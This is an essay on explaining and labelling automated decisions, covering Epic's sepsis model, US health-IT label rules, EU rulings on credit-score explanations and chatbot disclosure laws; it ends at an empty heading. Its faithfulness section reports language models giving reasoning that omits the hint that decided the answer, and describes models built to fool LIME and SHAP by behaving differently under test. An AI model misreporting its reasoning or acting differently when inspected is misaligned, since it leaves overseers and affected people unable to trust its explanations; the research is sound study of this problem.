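The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a different conclusion that year in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, a readable model is often as accurate as one that nobody can follow. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as the commercial program COMPAS. Someone using those rules could also notice that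 a clerk had entered the wrong number of offences, whereas a good average accuracy would not reveal the error. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an unreadable model when a readable one performs as well.

London and Rudin both want developers to measure accuracy, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The strength of Rudin's argument for readable models depends largely on whether one exists for the task. The argument is strong for decisions based on a short list of facts about a person, but weaker for driving, because nobody has produced a readable system that turns camera images into steering as safely as Waymo's does. Insisting on one today would mean giving up the reduction in injuries.

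London's comparison with medicine doesn't fully fit Waymo either. An aspirin tablet contains the same drug as it did decades ago, so old evidence still applies, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. Drug trials also assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups are likely to be similar, while Waymo has to adjust for differences between the driving its cars do and the driving people do.

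### Which products have outcomes people can count?

Driving suits this kind of argument unusually well because crashes are visible, the law requires companies to report them, and states keep records of human crashes for comparison. Weather forecasting also suits it, since anyone can compare an AI model's forecast with the weather a few days later, and do so thousands of times, without knowing how the model works.

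For many other products, the most important outcomes are hard to see. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Each user of X sees only their own feed, so researchers have to compare many feeds to detect a political tilt. When ChatGPT encouraged bad plans in April 2025, nobody recorded how many people acted on its advice or how it harmed them. Even with a complete list of known harms, calculating a rate would require a count of the relevant conversations.

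Counting failures is also a bad way to learn about catastrophes, because people shouldn't have to wait for one to happen. A company may have no catastrophic failures in millions of uses and still have little evidence about a rare situation that none of those uses involved. It needs other evidence about such situations, such as targeted tests, safeguards and some understanding of the system.

Hospitals widely used some software that predicts illness before outside researchers checked the predictions and found them much less accurate than the developer had reported. This happened even though errors in such software seem easier to count, since doctors eventually learn which patients became ill.

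## Hospital prediction software: a label for the people who use it

Epic Systems supplies many American hospitals with electronic health record software, which stores patients' notes and test results. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Sepsis is worth predicting because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

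### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis model a discrimination score of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk rating to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For example, suppose two patients with sepsis have risk ratings of 8 and 4, and three patients without it have ratings of 7, 3 and 2. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only the pair rated 4 and 7, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83.

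Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The discrimination score was 0.63. The published figures imply these results at the alert level the hospital used:

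| | Model raised an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert could have helped most when doctors had not treated sepsis promptly, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases.

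MedCity News (2021) misread the model's discrimination score when it reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have been useless, yet it would have classified about 93% correctly, because most patients don't get sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers agreed, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by hospitals' billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it considered more meaningful to doctors and patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests at other hospitals with scores ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.83.

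### The readable version was the worse one

The first version was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as a temperature, and each *b* is a fixed number set in training. Epic kept the formula from the public but said administrators at its customers' hospitals could see it. Someone who read it might have become suspicious, because one input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. But nobody could have worked out from the formula that the model would miss 1,709 cases in Michigan, because that also depended on the hospital's patients and on how quickly its doctors acted.

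Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so it is much harder to understand as a whole. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better on every measure at every site. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the results supported the company's figures. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

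The new version's results varied a good deal between sites. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert level so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert level needed, out of 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
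| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases the model could not score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row counts patients who had sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the other 69.9% of sepsis cases. If the unscored cases count as misses, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

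False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The study didn't measure whether the alerts save lives. It may also overstate the model's accuracy, because a case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion from this less likely.

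### Thirty-one facts on a label

A hospital choosing a sepsis-prediction tool needs to know how the developer defined sepsis, who tested the tool and what its limits are. The US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) issued a rule, HTI-1, that required makers of certified health-record software to show users this kind of information from the end of 2024. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

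The rule covers predictive tools, meaning those that learn relationships from training or example data. It lists 31 facts, which fall roughly into seven groups. The right-hand column below fills in some of them for Epic's second version, using published research rather than Epic's own label.

| Group | Examples of entries | Epic's second version |
|---|---|---|
| Output and funding | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces | A risk score from 0 to 100 |
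| Purpose | Intended patients and users, role in the decision | Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis |
| Known limits | Situations in which not to use it | The first hour, if there is no blood count |
| Training data | Which patients it covers, whether race is an input | Adjusted on each hospital's past adult patients |
| Fairness | How the developer looked for bias and reduced it | An outside audit found no major gaps by age, sex or race beyond those linked to sepsis rates |
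| Validation | Who tested it elsewhere, and the results | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems |
| Maintenance | How often the developer checks and updates it | A new version four years after the first |

Developers must supply these facts for tools that are part of their certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains. If a hospital builds a tool itself or buys it elsewhere, the record software only has to provide a place for the information. Developers can leave some entries blank, including those on outside validation, as long as the software shows users that the information is missing. The rule therefore doesn't require outside testing, though a blank entry is a useful warning to a buyer.

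### The decision to remove it

ONC has since decided to drop the label. Its HTI-5 proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes 14 and revises seven, and that one of the revisions eliminates the label. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which included watching for a decline in accuracy, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, but the label remains mandatory until the rule takes effect on 28 December.

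Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons. ONC says that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that the cost of complying discouraged investment. It also thinks the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a separate federal rule against discrimination in health care.

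The government estimates that all the changes in HTI-5 together, including the one to the label, will save $108.1 million a year indefinitely, which has a present value of $1.55 billion.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters argued that its main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety, rather than the doctors and nurses on a ward. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the requirement "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level", according to HealthLeaders.

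The objection about readers is strong. A description of the training data is no use to a nurse who gets an alert at night, but it is useful to a committee choosing between two products. If few clinicians open the label, that is a good reason to stop displaying it at the bedside, but not to stop collecting the information. A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A federal rule gave large and small hospitals the same information, whereas in contract negotiations a large hospital system can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

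### Does the FDA's paperwork fill the gap?

Many of the prediction tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For the tools it does review, the public documents often leave out information a buyer would want. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 93 did not report an evaluation at more than one site, and 59 did not give the number of patients or cases in the evaluation. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar gaps in the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages.

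These studies measured what the public can read. A developer may have more information that it gave to the FDA or never published. A disclosure rule can easily fix that kind of gap.

There seems to be little published research on how often anyone opens the HTI-1 labels, so ONC's claim that clinicians rarely do is plausible but hard to check. A related experiment suggests that bedside information has a limited effect even when clinicians see it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With help from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI, which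 was not a significant improvement over the model alone. Clinicians still followed the model even though many of the highlights pointed to irrelevant parts of the image. A warning that the model had failed in a specific group, such as patients over 80, might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Testing a tool where it will be used

Even an accurate label can't tell a hospital how a tool will perform on its own patients. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the illness is:

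correct alerts = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* is the share of them the model flags, and *c* is the share of other patients it does not flag. Suppose *s* is 60% and *c* is 90%. In a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, about 28% of alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 2% do, about 11% of alerts are correct, although the model is just as good at recognising sepsis.

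The alert level also has to suit the hospital. Epic's second version needed a level of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory to catch the same share of cases. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but missed many more patients. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals test the model locally.

The usual way to do this is to run the model for a while without showing its scores to staff, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. If a model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases to measure that share to within five percentage points. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four health systems, that means about 11,000 visits. Measuring it to within ten points takes about 2,800 visits. A big hospital can collect that many in weeks, but a small one may need years and would do better to combine results with similar hospitals.

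Many hospitals that use predictive models don't test them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals said they used such models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test, so leaving testing to each buyer gives the patients of poorer hospitals less protection.

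A hospital should also keep checking a tool after adopting it, by recording when staff overrule it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has a pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies supplying the AI are paid partly from the money that refusals save. Nonalgorithmic describes records from Texas in which the AI approved 62% of requests, a figure that rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians had therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. WISeR handles payment decisions rather than diagnoses, but a log of overruled sepsis alerts would be just as useful.

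Local testing can't replace the label. It shows a hospital how well a tool works on its own patients, but not who was left out of the training data or when the developer plans to change the model. The label also helps the hospital decide what to test. For example, a hospital warned about missing blood counts would check how many of its sepsis patients arrive without one.

### What developers can disclose without explaining the model

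None of the 31 facts on the label requires a developer to explain how the model reaches a particular prediction. Epic could fill in the label as easily for its second version as for its first, although the second model is much harder to interpret. Epic knows which patients' records it used and what results it got, can say whether anyone else has tested the tool, and can admit what it doesn't know. Developers could therefore realistically be required to fill in the label even for neural networks whose weights nobody can interpret.

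The Michigan study also shows how such a duty should work. A label that gave only Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 would have misled hospitals, even though the figure was accurate under Epic's definition of sepsis. Alongside the score, buyers need to see what the developer counted as a correct prediction, whether the model made it before doctors had acted, and who measured the model's accuracy.

A chatbot is harder to label because it has no single purpose or group of intended users, so no one score can sum up its accuracy. A developer could still fill in a label for a particular use, such as summarising a patient's notes.

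However, a label describes the tool as a whole. A hospital can learn from it how often the sepsis model is wrong, but the label doesn't explain why the model gave a particular patient a low score.

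## A refused phone contract in Austria: the right to an explanation of the logic

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a company turns them down because of an automated score. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out what that right includes, in a case about an Austrian phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### CK's case

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a phone contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her a poor risk. CK asked D&B for an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision significantly affects them. D&B had given the operator the score,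 and the operator had refused the contract, but in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

D&B told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but refused to say more, citing trade secrecy. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal of her phone contract even harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that D&B had not explained enough. The company disclosed nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had complied.

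CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the formula, the value D&B had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how, even if the calculation is complicated. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either one. The court reasoned that people have a right to contest these decisions and can't do so properly without knowing the reasons. It added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of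 how far different data would have changed the result. D&B also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had shown CK.

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

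A formula can still be useful, since an expert could use it to recalculate CK's score. The CJEU did not give CK a right to see other people's scores in order to check D&B's explanation. If D&B claims secrecy, the authority or court may be the only one able to check the explanation, and will need enough technical expertise to do so.

### Rulings and guidance since

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned credit agencies through their trade association that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough. The explanation has to address the individual's own case, and agencies can be fined for not providing one. In August 2025 an Austrian federal court applied the judgment to another agency, KSV1870, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

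Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was more cautious in four cases against SCHUFA that it decided on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA had already sent the claimants tables of their scores, with a risk rating for each type of data (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*), but they wanted to know how it had combined those ratings. SCHUFA won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. But the written reasons are less favourable to the company, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). If a score really decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and a general claim of secrecy does not excuse it from doing so.

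The ruling also makes it easier to prove that the score was decisive. According to the lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, courts will presume that the score was the reason if a company refuses a contract soon after receiving it. Hubrig objects that people who have not yet suffered a disadvantage have no right to the deeper explanation. This limitation matters because people can ask to see their data and correct mistakes before applying for a loan, but they can't find out whether SCHUFA gives some harmless fact too much weight.

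The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the same law for suspending drivers automatically and telling them too little about how it did so, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

### Counterfactuals and attribution scores

The CJEU's suggestion about different data resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. For example, suppose a lender accepts anyone who scores at least 60 on this invented formula:

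score = 40 + 10 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 8 × (late payments) + 2 × (years at current address)

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has two late payments on record and moved a year ago. The score is 40 + 20 − 16 + 2 = 46, so the lender refuses. Any of these changes would have reversed the decision:

| Change in the applicant's data | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of €3,400 | 60 |
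| No late payments | 62 |
| Eight years at the address | 60 |
| One late payment and an income of €2,600 | 60 |

A feature-attribution method instead divides the score among the facts that produced it. It compares the applicant with a reference person and calculates how much each difference added to or subtracted from the score. In the next table, the average applicant earns €3,500, has 0.5 late payments and has lived at the same address for five years. Among applicants who only just passed, the averages are €2,000, one late payment and four years at the same address.

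| | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −15 | 0 |
| Late payments | −12 | −8 |
| Years at address | −8 | −6 |
| Total difference in score | −35 | −14 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal in one column and not a reason in the other. Both are correct, so an attribution means little unless the lender also says who it compared the applicant with.

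In a neural network, the effect of one fact usually depends on the others. A popular method called SHAP deals with this by switching the facts one at a time from a reference person's values to the applicant's, and estimating each fact's average effect over every possible order. Suppose a network gives everyone a score of 80 except people with both a low income and late payments, who get 50. If the applicant has both problems and the reference person has neither, the first switch has no effect and the second lowers the score by 30 points, so SHAP attributes a 15-point drop to each fact. The applicant might conclude that clearing the late payments would add 15 points, but a counterfactual would correctly show a gain of 30.

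### Could a neural network's developer comply?

A developer whose network scores people from a short list of facts could do most of what the CJEU asked without understanding the weights. The developer knows which data it used and can change them and run the network again. With 30 facts and 20 possible values for each, changing one fact at a time takes 600 runs. Trying every combination of values for every pair of facts takes 174,000 runs, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes if the network is small.

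There are also more efficient ways to search. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations in 2018, proposed looking for the altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f* is the model, *y*′ is the score the person needs, and *d* measures how far the altered data are from the real data *x*. A larger λ puts more emphasis on reaching the score and less on keeping the changes small.

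The German court's standard is harder to meet with a network, because a network has no fixed weight for each type of data. The developer would have to offer attributions for the particular person, which depend on a reference. A court might accept these attributions, or it might decide that they do not describe how the score came about.

Complexity was not the main obstacle in these disputes, though. Slides by Blasek (2025) show that people scored by SCHUFA learned the general method, such as logistic regression, but not how much each fact counted toward their scores. SCHUFA could easily have explained such a simple model but chose not to.

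A lender that gave an application to a language model would have a harder task. It could edit the text and ask again, but it could not try every possible edit, and the model may answer differently each time. Asking the model which change would have mattered is easier but unreliable. Harry Mayne and colleagues tried this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), using tasks such as predicting a person's income from a few facts. The models usually proposed changes that altered their answer but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they tended to propose one too small to alter the answer.

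### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the decision. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" seems to require this, but an unfaithful explanation can still be convincing and may even predict the outcome. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described doing a sum by carrying the one, which would have given the right answer, but it had used a different method.

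Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that this uncertainty extends to the reasoning that language models write before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A rejected applicant who read such reasoning could easily miss the fact that decided the application. Both models are now old, but newer ones can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

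Explanation tools for simpler models can also fail, particularly if a company wants them to. Two such tools, LIME and SHAP, test a model by feeding it many slightly altered examples, which often don't resemble real people. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or sex on real data but switched to a harmless rule when an example looked artificial. The tools then often reported the harmless rule. Volkswagen's engine software used a similar switch, and in both cases an inspector with access to the code could find it.

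A counterfactual is harder to fake because anyone who can query the model can test it, but the company chooses which one to give. Suppose the applicant in the example above never paid late, and the two late payments belong to someone with a similar name. The company could truthfully say, "You would have been accepted with an income of €3,400," and the applicant would not learn of the mistake. They would notice it immediately if the company said, "You would have been accepted with no late payments." Since the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, a company should have to give several counterfactuals that involve different facts, including any damaging entry in the person's record.

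An explanation of one decision can't show whether the model treats groups unfairly. A network could use postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic minority, and each applicant would learn only that a different postcode would have helped. Finding the pattern requires data on many applicants, which a regulator can demand but an individual usually can't. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes recent work by three German researchers who argue that popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. That is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone, though they can still reveal something important, such as a false entry in an applicant's data.

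### Article 86 and the American rule

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right, which covers high-risk uses of AI on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. If a decision based on such a system significantly harms someone, the organisation that used it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. But an explanation of the "main elements" may need less detail than the GDPR requires, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. CK would therefore still rely on the GDPR.

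Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made this year postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal for those amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, so someone could argue that the right already exists, though it is unlikely to be much use before the definition applies.

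Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive has given European borrowers the right to request an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. SmarterArticles points out that automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result. The directive would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract like hers is not a credit agreement.

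American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a rule called Regulation B.

| | Decisions covered | Who explains | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | The company that made the decision, or the score behind it | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The lender | The logic, risks and effect of that processing |
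| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B (US) | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the actual reasons, even when applicants may not see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. Telling them that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to say so. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned that lenders could not use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse.

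The American rule is practical because a lender can send the same kind of short notice to everyone it refuses, while Europeans usually have to ask for an explanation. But the commentary lets lenders choose reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the example above, the first comparison would put income at the top of the list, and the second would put late payments there and leave income out. Neither lender would have to tell the applicant how much needed to change. A European explanation based on counterfactuals would be more useful for that.

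### Should the law require readable models?

Lawmakers could require readable models for decisions like these whenever such models perform as well as opaque ones, as Cynthia Rudin proposes. That would avoid much of the risk that an explanation misstates how the model reached its decision. A lender using the formula above could explain a refusal by showing the applicant the calculation, without a separate tool.

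Credit scoring is a promising use for readable models. In 2018 Rudin's team entered the scoring company FICO's competition to explain decisions about home loans. The team built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best unreadable ones it tried on the same data. It used one dataset with a modest number of facts about each applicant, so the result may not hold for every lender.

The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess take the opposite view in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). In their study of consumer lending, complex models worked better than simple, fully transparent ones for both lenders and a regulator concerned about unequal treatment. The regulator had to examine the complex models with tools designed for that concern, because general explanation tools were much less useful. They conclude that banning complex models wastes their benefits unless the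 lender's and regulator's interests differ greatly.

The cost of a small loss in accuracy is fairly easy to estimate. If a lender makes 100,000 loans and a readable model raises the default rate from 4.0% to 4.2%, 200 more loans default. At an assumed loss of €5,000 each, that costs €1 million, or €10 a loan. Borrowers would probably pay part of this through higher interest, and the less accurate model would also refuse some people who would have repaid. Lenders sometimes object that applicants would manipulate a score they understood. That is a fair worry about facts that are easy to fake, but applicants who improve their score by paying their bills on time pose little risk to the lender.

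SCHUFA has moved some way towards a readable score without a law that bans other kinds. In March 2026 it introduced a score that adds up points for twelve criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls this one of the most significant changes in German credit scoring in recent years. By June the German consumer federation (vzbv) had collected complaints about how clear the new score was, which it reports in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). People can read such a score and still not know why a particular criterion matters or whether the points are fair.

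A sensible law would put the burden of proof on the lender, for example by requiring a readable model unless the lender showed, using data on its own past borrowers, that an unreadable one was substantially more accurate. Lenders have this data, although it leaves out the people they refused. The case for a readable model is particularly strong for contracts like CK's. Even if a customer paid nothing on a two-year contract at €10 a month, the operator would lose only €240, so a slightly better prediction would be worth very little.

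## Chatbots: what users are told and what they do with it

The rights in CK's case apply when a company makes an important decision about someone. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a pension gets advice rather than a decision, so those rights rarely help. Other laws require chatbot developers to disclose information, but mostly to regulators, business customers or the public.

### Who has a right to what

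Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that this should help people avoid relying on AI too much and adjust their trust in what it produces. One example it gives is a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system". A single prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though riskier uses, such as health advice and AI companions, are likely to need reminders. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

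The notice stops people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, which is useful on a customer service line. But the people who took bad plans to ChatGPT in April 2025 presumably knew it was an AI. Reliable and unreliable chatbots would carry the same notice, so it can't help anyone decide how far to trust one.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* requires much more, but not for users. A developer must document how it trained and tested a model and what the tests found, and give this to regulators on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations well. The public gets a summary of the training data. A company that builds a homework helper on someone else's model has a right to learn about the model's limitations, but the pupils who use the helper don't.

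California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the ones that take the most computing to train. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says these developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. The report includes the release date, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way for users to contact the developer. The largest developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The reports also cover the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

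New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar public reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the act's other main duty, which is to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Users won't see those reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law. The act mainly covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an update that flattered millions of users would probably not count.

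| Who receives it | EU AI Act | California | New York, from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Notice that they are talking to an AI | A way to contact the developer | No separate notice |
| Business customer | The model's capabilities and limitations | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Regulator | Training and test records, on request | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
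| Public | Summary of training data | Model report and safety framework | Model report and safety framework |

California goes slightly further for companion chatbots. Another state law, SB 243, requires operators to remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI and to warn that these chatbots may not suit some minors.

Illinois has a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress has not passed one, though Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). A House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would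 also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the wording, either draft could remove the disclosures that states require before anything replaces them.

### What companies choose to publish

Many developers publish more than the law requires, including long system cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they made public about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

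The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which used new criteria and added some secretive companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell for companies included in both 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some had stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

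IBM scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so a company can disclose most of this if it wants to. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses did far better than the rest, earning around five times as many points for disclosing how they built their models. This is probably because large customers, unlike people with free ChatGPT accounts, can refuse to buy until they get answers.

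The index measures what companies publish, so a company could score highly for a bad product that it described fully. It also covers models that are now old, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Still, no company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters to anyone who compares chatbots by their test results. A model that has seen the questions before may score highly without being any better at new ones.

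### Showing users the inside of a chatbot

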